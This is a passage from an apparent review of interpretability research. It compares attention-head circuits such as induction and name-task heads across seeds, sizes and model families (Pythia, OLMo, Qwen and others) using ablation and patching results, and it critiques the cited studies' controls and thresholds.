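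This isn't fully independent evidence, because the clarifying word comes directly before the noun and any previous-token head would attend to it. When the researchers separated the two words, as in "friendly sort of lamb", one of the two leading heads in the standard release of the 14-million-parameter model attended to "of", while the other still attended to "friendly".

Retrained copies of a model can acquire an ability at different times even if they form an attention pattern at the same time. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, gave ten seeds of each of five Pythia sizes a prompt with a repeated sequence of numbers and recorded when the right continuation first became the model's top prediction. The timing varied widely between seeds of the same size, and some of the smaller models never succeeded. All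 ten seeds succeeded at both 160 and 410 million parameters.

Much of the contrast probably comes from the different measures. Trott averaged attention over whole stories, and Aoyama and colleagues averaged over many random sequences and found similar timing for induction heads across three seeds. Baherwani and colleagues used a single prompt and counted only whether the right token came first, so a small difference between two models can greatly shift the recorded point. Attention was still involved, because when they inserted the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after the jump into the snapshot before it, the earlier model gained most of the ability.

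### How many heads carry the answer

None of these comparisons tests whether heads in different copies have the same causal role. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in ten training runs of Pythia-160M in *The price of knowing how a network computes*. They patched the activations of a few heads at a time, only at the last position, and called a set of heads sufficient if patching them made the model prefer the counterfactual prompt's answer in more than 90 percent of 1,000 prompt pairs.

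On the Mary-and-John name task, all ten runs were 91 to 99 percent accurate, but the smallest sufficient set had one head in two runs, two heads in four runs and three heads in three runs. In the remaining run, the smallest set found had five heads. The exact counts depend on the 90 percent threshold for sufficiency, since a set that succeeds 89 percent of the time needs another head. But the threshold cannot explain the whole difference, because the strongest single head was enough for 99.4 percent of prompts in one run and 23.6 percent in another.

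Induction was spread over more heads. The search went up to 12 heads and found no smaller sufficient set in any run. The heads that are not replaced still promote the original answer, so changing it probably requires replacing most of the induction heads together. The test covers only what heads write at the last position, so it leaves out the previous-token heads, which act earlier in the prompt. For a circuit this redundant, matching heads one by one could find a good counterpart for each head without showing that the two copies divide the work in the same way.

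The division of work among heads can also change within one run. In the run that He and colleagues followed most closely, accuracy on the name task stayed between 94 and 100 percent from step 20,000 to the end of training. Over the same period, the share of prompts for which the best single head was enough fell from a peak of 93 percent to 29 percent, and the smallest sufficient set they found grew from one head to five.

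## Do different model families and sizes have the same heads?

Models from different families differ in more than their seed. They can have different training texts, tokenizers, numbers of heads and attention designs, so an exact copy of a head in another family is unlikely. Weaker kinds of agreement are still possible, and comparisons between families can support three different claims:

| Claim | What would support it |
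|---|---|
| The procedure runs | The same search returns a list of heads in every model |
| The role recurs | Every model has heads with the same attention pattern, and removing them harms the same behaviour |
| The components correspond | A particular head in one model matches a particular head in another in where it attends, what it writes and which predictions depend on it |

A search can return a list in every model even if the heads on those lists have nothing in common.

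### Induction heads in three billion-parameter models

Xu made the most direct comparison for induction, testing Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B at the end of training. Pythia was trained on the Pile, and the other two were trained mainly on DCLM, a newer web collection. All three have 16 layers, but Pythia has 128 heads and the other two have 256 each.

Xu screened every head at the usual selectivity threshold of 50 and zeroed those that passed. The table shows how many of 2,000 test sequences, each with one repeated pair, each model continued correctly. Layer and head numbers start at zero.

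| Model | Induction heads (layer:head) | All heads in place | Induction heads removed | Random heads from the same layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4:4, 7:0, 7:1 | 81 | 5 | 88 |
| OLMo 1B | 2:11, 4:12, 12:8 | 20 | 1 | 44 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 5:10, 7:0, 9:8, 12:14 | 96 | 0 | 26 |

Removing three or four heads eliminates nearly every correct answer in all three models, which suggests that heads with the same role recur across models. But even before removal, the models' accuracies are only 4.05, 1.00 and 4.80 percent. Random guessing would be right about 0.01 percent of the time, so the models do perform some induction. The test may be hard because only one pair repeats, and a single matching token is weak evidence for what comes next.

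A low starting accuracy also makes it hard to compare the damage from ablation with a control. Ablation can lower Pythia's accuracy by at most 4 points, but accuracy rose to 36 percent when Xu removed one random set of 11 heads as a control for a looser threshold. In OLMo, removing random heads changed the number of correct answers by 24, and removing induction heads changed it by 19 in the opposite direction.

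The contrast is smallest in OLMoE, where the induction heads' effect is only 1.4 times that of the random heads. Xu attributes this to the many other heads involved in induction in the same layers. Further controls fit this explanation. When a threshold of 10 excluded the weaker induction heads from the random sets, accuracy stayed at 3.85 percent or higher in all nine draws. On web text, at positions where the next token had already appeared, removing OLMoE's four induction heads affected accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random heads.

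The size of the circuit depends on the threshold:

| Minimum selectivity | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Not reported | 2 heads, 1 correct answer left | 3 heads, about 1 left |
| 50 | 3 heads, 5 left | 3 heads, 1 left | 4 heads, 0 left |
| 30 | 6 heads, 1 left | No further drop | The same 4 heads, 0 left |
| 10 | 11 heads, 0 left | No further drop | No further drop |

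Xu concludes that the circuit takes a different form in each model, with two highly specialised heads in OLMo, four less specialised ones in OLMoE and at least six in Pythia. But the three heads added in Pythia when the threshold drops from 50 to 30 account for only four correct answers out of 2,000. A test with higher baseline accuracy could show whether the difference is real.

The number of induction heads doesn't rise steadily with model size either. At a threshold of 50, Pythia 410M has eleven and Pythia 1B has three. The larger model has a third as many heads in total, each four times as wide, so the count partly reflects how the designers divided the model into heads.

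The heads' positions also differ between models. OLMo's two most selective induction heads are in layers 2 and 4, while OLMoE has none before layer 5. Pythia and OLMoE both have an induction head numbered 7:0, but only by coincidence.

### What removing previous-token heads adds

If induction works by K-composition, removing previous-token heads should stop it too. Xu removed the eight or nine heads in each model whose strongest pattern was attention to the previous token and whose selectivity was at least 100. The number of correct answers fell to 0 in Pythia and OLMo and to 6 in OLMoE. This suggests the models share the two-step structure as well as the final lookup.

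However, the ablation of the previous-token heads has no separate control. The paper's control figures for these heads are identical to those for the induction heads, although the two groups differ in size and layers. Many previous-token heads are in the first four layers, where an ablation can do widespread damage. In OLMo and OLMoE, the two groups also share some heads, so the two ablations are fully separate only in Pythia.

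A strong previous-token head may not be part of the induction circuit. OLMo's strongest is in layer 11, too late to supply the induction heads in layers 2 and 4. OLMoE's strongest is in layer 8, after two of its four induction heads. Xu's screen finds heads with the right attention pattern, but it does not test which of them the induction heads read from. Patching the connection between two heads would test that.

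### One task, three attention patterns

Induction is a favourable case for comparing families because researchers already understand its mechanism well. In another study, Xu tested the same three models on four multi-step tasks, this time using mean ablation. One of the tasks was indirect object identification, the Mary-and-John name task.

All three models can do the name task. Each gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in at least 99.6 percent of 500 prompts. The right name is the top prediction in 90 percent of prompts for Pythia and 88 percent for OLMo, but only 59 percent for OLMoE, which often predicts a word that isn't a name.

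Xu looked for four attention patterns known from the circuit found by hand in GPT-2 small: those of previous-token heads, induction heads, heads that attend to the right name, and heads that attend to the repeated name. This last group helps the model avoid answering with the repeated name. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the mean and standard deviation for ten random sets of heads from the same layers in brackets.

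| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Top five for the right name | +7 (+2.7 ± 4.0) | −17 (−9.6 ± 8.8) | −18 (−0.5 ± 5.1) |
| Top five for the repeated name | −33 (−4.4 ± 7.3) | −32 (−6.6 ± 9.3) | +1 (−10.6 ± 13.5) |

Removing previous-token heads does the most damage in Pythia, but it raises accuracy in OLMo and OLMoE. OLMo is hurt most by removing heads that attend to the repeated name, and OLMoE by removing heads that attend to the correct name.

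The ten draws make some of this evidence look weaker. Xu's original control for OLMo's repeated-name heads was a single draw that raised accuracy by 5 points, so Xu called the contrast infinite. Over ten draws, the control lowered accuracy by 6.6 points on average. Removing the repeated-name heads still lowered accuracy clearly more than that, but the effect of removing OLMo's right-name heads was within one standard deviation of their control's. In OLMoE, Xu reports that removing the right-name heads had 34 times the effect of the control. The contrast is real, but the ratio is large mainly because the control's average effect is close to zero.

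Pythia's 82-point drop is the largest in the table, but Xu did not run the ten-draw control for previous-token heads. General damage to the model is a less likely explanation, though, because the same removal left Pythia's accuracy on the later-year task unchanged.

The models are also similar in a way that accuracy doesn't show. Removing the repeated-name heads from OLMoE barely changed its accuracy but reduced the logit difference between the two names from 3.95 to 0.95. These heads therefore seem to influence the choice between the names in all three models. All fifteen heads are also at similar depths, in layers 8 to 13.

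The same distinction helps explain why OLMoE improved by 26 points without its previous-token heads. It already ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.6 percent of prompts, so nearly all of the gain must come from prompts where another word had ranked first. The ablation mainly made the model predict a name more often, rather than improving its choice between the two names.

In Pythia, the right-name and repeated-name heads can partly make up for each other. Removing both groups lowered accuracy by 53 points, far more than removing either alone, and the model then scored the wrong name higher on average. A head that seems useless or harmful by itself can therefore still support the task, which complicates any comparison that tests only one group at a time.

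Xu had only one training run of each model, so some of these differences may come from the seed. He and colleagues found large differences on this task even between seeds of Pythia-160M. Xu acknowledges that retraining one of the billion-parameter models might change which attention pattern matters most.

### Three more tasks

The other tasks were to name a later year, to continue a series such as the days of the week, and to recall which of two cities a person lives in. For each task, Xu also selected five heads that attend to a position the task seems to require. These are the most damaging groups, with the change in accuracy in percentage points:

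| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Previous token, −82 | Repeated name, −32 | Right name, −18 |
| Later year | Starting year, −69 | No clear effect | Previous token, −6 |
| Next in a series | Current token, −38 | Current token, −81 | Previous token, −58 |
| Person and city | Mixed group, −16 | Previous token, −32 | Previous token, −38 |

Xu emphasises that no two of the twelve combinations share both an attention pattern and an effect size. This is weak evidence that the combinations differ, because effect sizes almost never match exactly. Five of the twelve match if only the pattern is compared, with previous-token heads coming first in each. On the city task, OLMo and OLMoE also depend on these heads to a similar degree.

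The clearest result is Pythia's on the later-year task, where removing ten random sets of heads had no effect. The series task is harder to interpret. OLMo's five heads are all in the first layer, and removing five random heads from that layer lowered performance by 57.5 points on average. In Pythia, the random control lowered performance by an average of 21 points, with a standard deviation of 29.5.

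The label "current token" is also misleading for Pythia. The head that ranks highest for this pattern, 3:5, is the model's strongest previous-token head, with 91 percent of its attention on the previous token and only 7 percent on the current one. In OLMo, the top heads for the series task do attend mostly to the current token, so the same label covers two different roles.

The procedure needed adjusting for the city task. Removing the five heads that the screen ranked highest raised Pythia's accuracy from 49 to 86 percent. Four of the five were mainly attention sinks. When Xu excluded sinks and removed the next-highest-ranked heads instead, accuracy fell from 49 to 33 percent, as expected if those heads help. Excluding sinks failed in OLMo because it discarded heads that support the task, and removing the remaining candidates had almost no effect.

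Xu therefore recommends removing each candidate head separately to see whether that head helps or hurts. The procedure runs on all three models, but a person still has to decide which attention patterns to try, supply the correct answers and choose the group with the largest effect.

Based on OLMoE's results, Xu suggests that mixture-of-experts models rely on previous-token heads for such tasks. The evidence is weak because OLMoE is the only mixture-of-experts model in the study, and on the later-year task, removing its previous-token heads does only 1.4 points more damage than removing the heads that attend to the starting year.

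### How many heads a task needs in Pythia and Qwen

Another way to compare families is to count how many heads a task depends on. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models. In Pythia, every head has its own queries, keys and values. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values to save memory.

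Venkatesh removed heads in order of importance until the model had lost 80 percent of its performance. The tasks were the name task, repeated random tokens, and facts such as the capital of France. The last column uses only facts that every model in the family got right.

| Model | Names | Repeated tokens | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | More than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
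| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that attention design is a better predictor than model size of how concentrated a circuit is. If so, some large models could be easier to study than smaller ones.

But one removal affects more heads in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia, because it disables a key-value head shared by six or seven query heads. For the name task, the five highest-scoring query heads in each Qwen model all share one key-value head, so their five ablations are identical. If the repeated-token test used the same ablation, the Qwen counts of 2, 6 and 6 could represent up to 14, 36 and 42 query heads. The two larger Pythia models needed 22 and 28, so the difference between the families could disappear or reverse.

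The control is also too weak. In the two larger Qwen models, the most important heads for names and facts are in the first layer, but for the name task, Venkatesh compared them with a random head from a middle layer. Xu's results for OLMo show that disabling random first-layer heads can do a lot of damage, so disabling a large part of Qwen's first layer might disrupt the processing of every token rather than a concentrated circuit.

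Some results are also inconsistent. For facts in Qwen2.5-0.5B, Venkatesh reports one removal in the table but eight in the text. Pythia-160M's loss on repeated tokens was 7.7 nats worse than random guessing, so Venkatesh infers that it has no working induction heads. But Xu found two heads in Pythia-160M whose removal cut induction accuracy from 4.7 to 0.05 percent, and Baherwani and colleagues found that all ten seeds of this size learned to continue a repeated sequence.

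Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training method. A fairer test would be to train otherwise identical models with and without grouped-query attention, then remove the same number of query heads from each. That would show whether grouped-query attention concentrates circuits, but equal head counts would still not show that two models have the same heads.

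### Supervised searches in six families

Standard circuit searches can also run on many model families. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) present CircuitKIT, a software library that combines 13 search methods, in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They used integrated gradients on six models with 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters, one each from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Phi families. Each search used correct answers and counterfactual prompts for the name task or the later-year task.

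The researchers changed only one setting between families, the model's name. In all twelve cases, the circuit recovered at least 91 percent of the behaviour when they set everything outside it to counterfactual values. But each circuit kept 70 percent of the model's heads and MLP blocks, so this is not a demanding test. When they set everything outside the circuit to zero instead, the name-task circuit recovered all of the behaviour in Phi-2 but only 24 percent in Gemma-2-2B.

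Seth and colleagues also report overlaps of 0.80 to 0.92, which could be mistaken for agreement between families. They measured overlap within each model, by repeating the search with three samples of prompts. Even two random selections of 70 percent of the components would have an expected overlap of about

$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7 + 0.7 - 0.7^2} = 0.54$$

The repeated searches therefore agree better than chance, but by less than a value of 0.80 suggests. This value doesn't measure whether a head in Llama corresponds to one in Gemma.

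Comparing lists of top-ranked components can be misleading even within one model. On the name task in GPT-2 small, Seth and colleagues tested a method that splits each activation into relevant and irrelevant parts. Its circuit recovered 89 percent of the behaviour with counterfactual values and all of it with zeros. However, 12 of its 15 top-ranked components were MLP blocks, and none of the 15 was among the researchers' 15 reference heads. The whole circuit is much larger than this list, so it could still include the reference heads. If two methods can rank components this differently in one model, different rankings in two models are weak evidence that the models use different mechanisms.

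### Inducing a rule instead of a token

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, found stronger evidence that a role recurs by studying a more abstract form of induction. They gave models false sums such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, followed by 3+3=. The model should infer that it has to add one to the usual answer and reply 7. It can't copy the answer, because 7 doesn't appear in the prompt.

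They compared these prompts with ordinary addition in Gemma-2 9B. They used path patching, which replaces a head's output only along a chosen route to a later component, and found three groups of heads. Previous-token heads attend from each unexpected answer, such as the 3 in 1+1=3, to the equals sign before it, where the model had prepared the ordinary answer. At the last equals sign, function-induction heads attend to the earlier answers and write parts of the "add one" rule. A third group, in the last two layers, appears to combine the results.

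This resembles ordinary induction because an earlier head marks a position and a later head retrieves the information. Ye and colleagues tested the function-induction heads by replacing the outputs of six with the outputs those same heads gave on ordinary addition. Accuracy on the false sums fell from 86 percent to zero, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect.

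Each head carries out part of the rule. For example, one raises the logit of the ordinary answer plus one, while another lowers the logit of the ordinary answer. The six heads also help with other tasks that shift an answer, such as moving each letter two places along the alphabet, although the model keeps some of its accuracy on those tasks without them.

When Ye and colleagues repeated the path patching in Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B, they found all three groups again, though the signals from the final group in Mistral were weaker and less consistent. The relative depth of the function-induction heads can differ between models. In Llama-2 they are in layers 29 to 31 of 32, while Gemma has important ones as early as layer 25 of 42.

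In Llama-2, none of these heads is among the function-vector heads that earlier researchers found in the layers before layer 20. Different heads can therefore carry information about a task, even within one model. The search also needed a lot of supervision, because the researchers supplied the false rule, both answers and the matching ordinary prompts.

### Different ways of building attention

Changing the attention mechanism can change the circuit. *Through the Bottleneck* (S, Sojitra and Chauhan, 2026) examines multi-head latent attention, a design from DeepSeek. In each layer, the model compresses the information for all heads' keys and values into one short vector, which reduces the memory needed to generate text. Position information reaches the keys by a separate route.

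The researchers trained a 24-layer model of this kind with 114 million parameters and eight heads per layer. All five induction heads they found were in layer 12, whereas Olsson and colleagues had found induction heads in several layers of ordinary transformers. The researchers suggest that heads in the same layer can form induction more efficiently because they share a compressed vector.

The result comes from one training run, and the researchers did not train a matching model with ordinary attention. They identified heads by their attention on short children's stories, where the induction scores were only 0.19 to 0.25. They did not remove the heads to test their effect. Every layer has its own compressed vector, so the design doesn't obviously prevent other layers from forming induction heads. Retraining the model with several seeds, with and without the compression, would show whether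 the design is responsible.

Diffusion language models differ more from ordinary transformers. They start with masked tokens and fill them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi (2026) trained small attention-only diffusion models with one to three layers, along with ordinary models of the same size.

Suppose the text contains W X A Y R in one place and W X [mask] Y R in another. An ordinary induction head can build its query from the current token, but here the mask hides that token. In the diffusion models, a previous-token head writes X and a next-token head writes Y, both at the masked position and at the position of A. Induction heads in the second layer match this information across the two positions and copy A to the mask. The earlier heads therefore change both the queries and the keys, so the circuit combines Q-composition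 with K-composition.

The circuit works about equally well whether the complete sequence comes before or after the masked one. In two-layer models, repetition improved the log-probability of the correct token by 4.13 nats in one direction and 4.07 in the other. One-layer models showed almost no induction, like ordinary one-layer transformers.

Catruna and Radoi tested which of the circuit's two inputs it uses by building prompts in which the token on the left supported one answer and the token on the right supported another. The models gave the two answers nearly equal probability. Removing the previous-token head shifted the prediction towards the answer supported by the right-hand token, and removing the next-token head shifted it towards the other answer.

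Six diffusion models, three with two layers and three with three layers, had the same organisation. Each had one dominant previous-token head, one dominant next-token head and four or five main induction heads in the second layer. Removing the previous-token head lowered the induction score by 2.1 to 3.3 nats, and removing the next-token head lowered it by 1.6 to 3.3 nats. The head numbers differed between runs.

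This is stronger evidence for a recurring role than attention patterns alone, because it combines several training runs with ablations and an analysis of the weights. It is limited to small models without MLP blocks and to artificial sequences. The role also recurs in a modified form, since an ordinary language model can't look ahead and so has no next-token head.

### Matching individual heads between families

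None of these comparisons pairs individual heads from different families and tests whether the two heads in each pair do the same thing. A complete one-to-one pairing is often impossible because the models have different numbers of heads.

Existing materials would still allow a partial test. Every word in Xu's four tasks is a single token in all three models, so the models' attention patterns on a prompt cover the same positions. Researchers could use these patterns to match heads between two models, as Bali and colleagues did for retrained copies, but would search across all layers. They could then remove the matched heads and check whether the same prompts fail in both models.

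Such a test would need several seeds of each model as a baseline. If heads match as poorly between two seeds of Pythia as between Pythia and OLMo, a low score cannot be attributed to the difference between the families.
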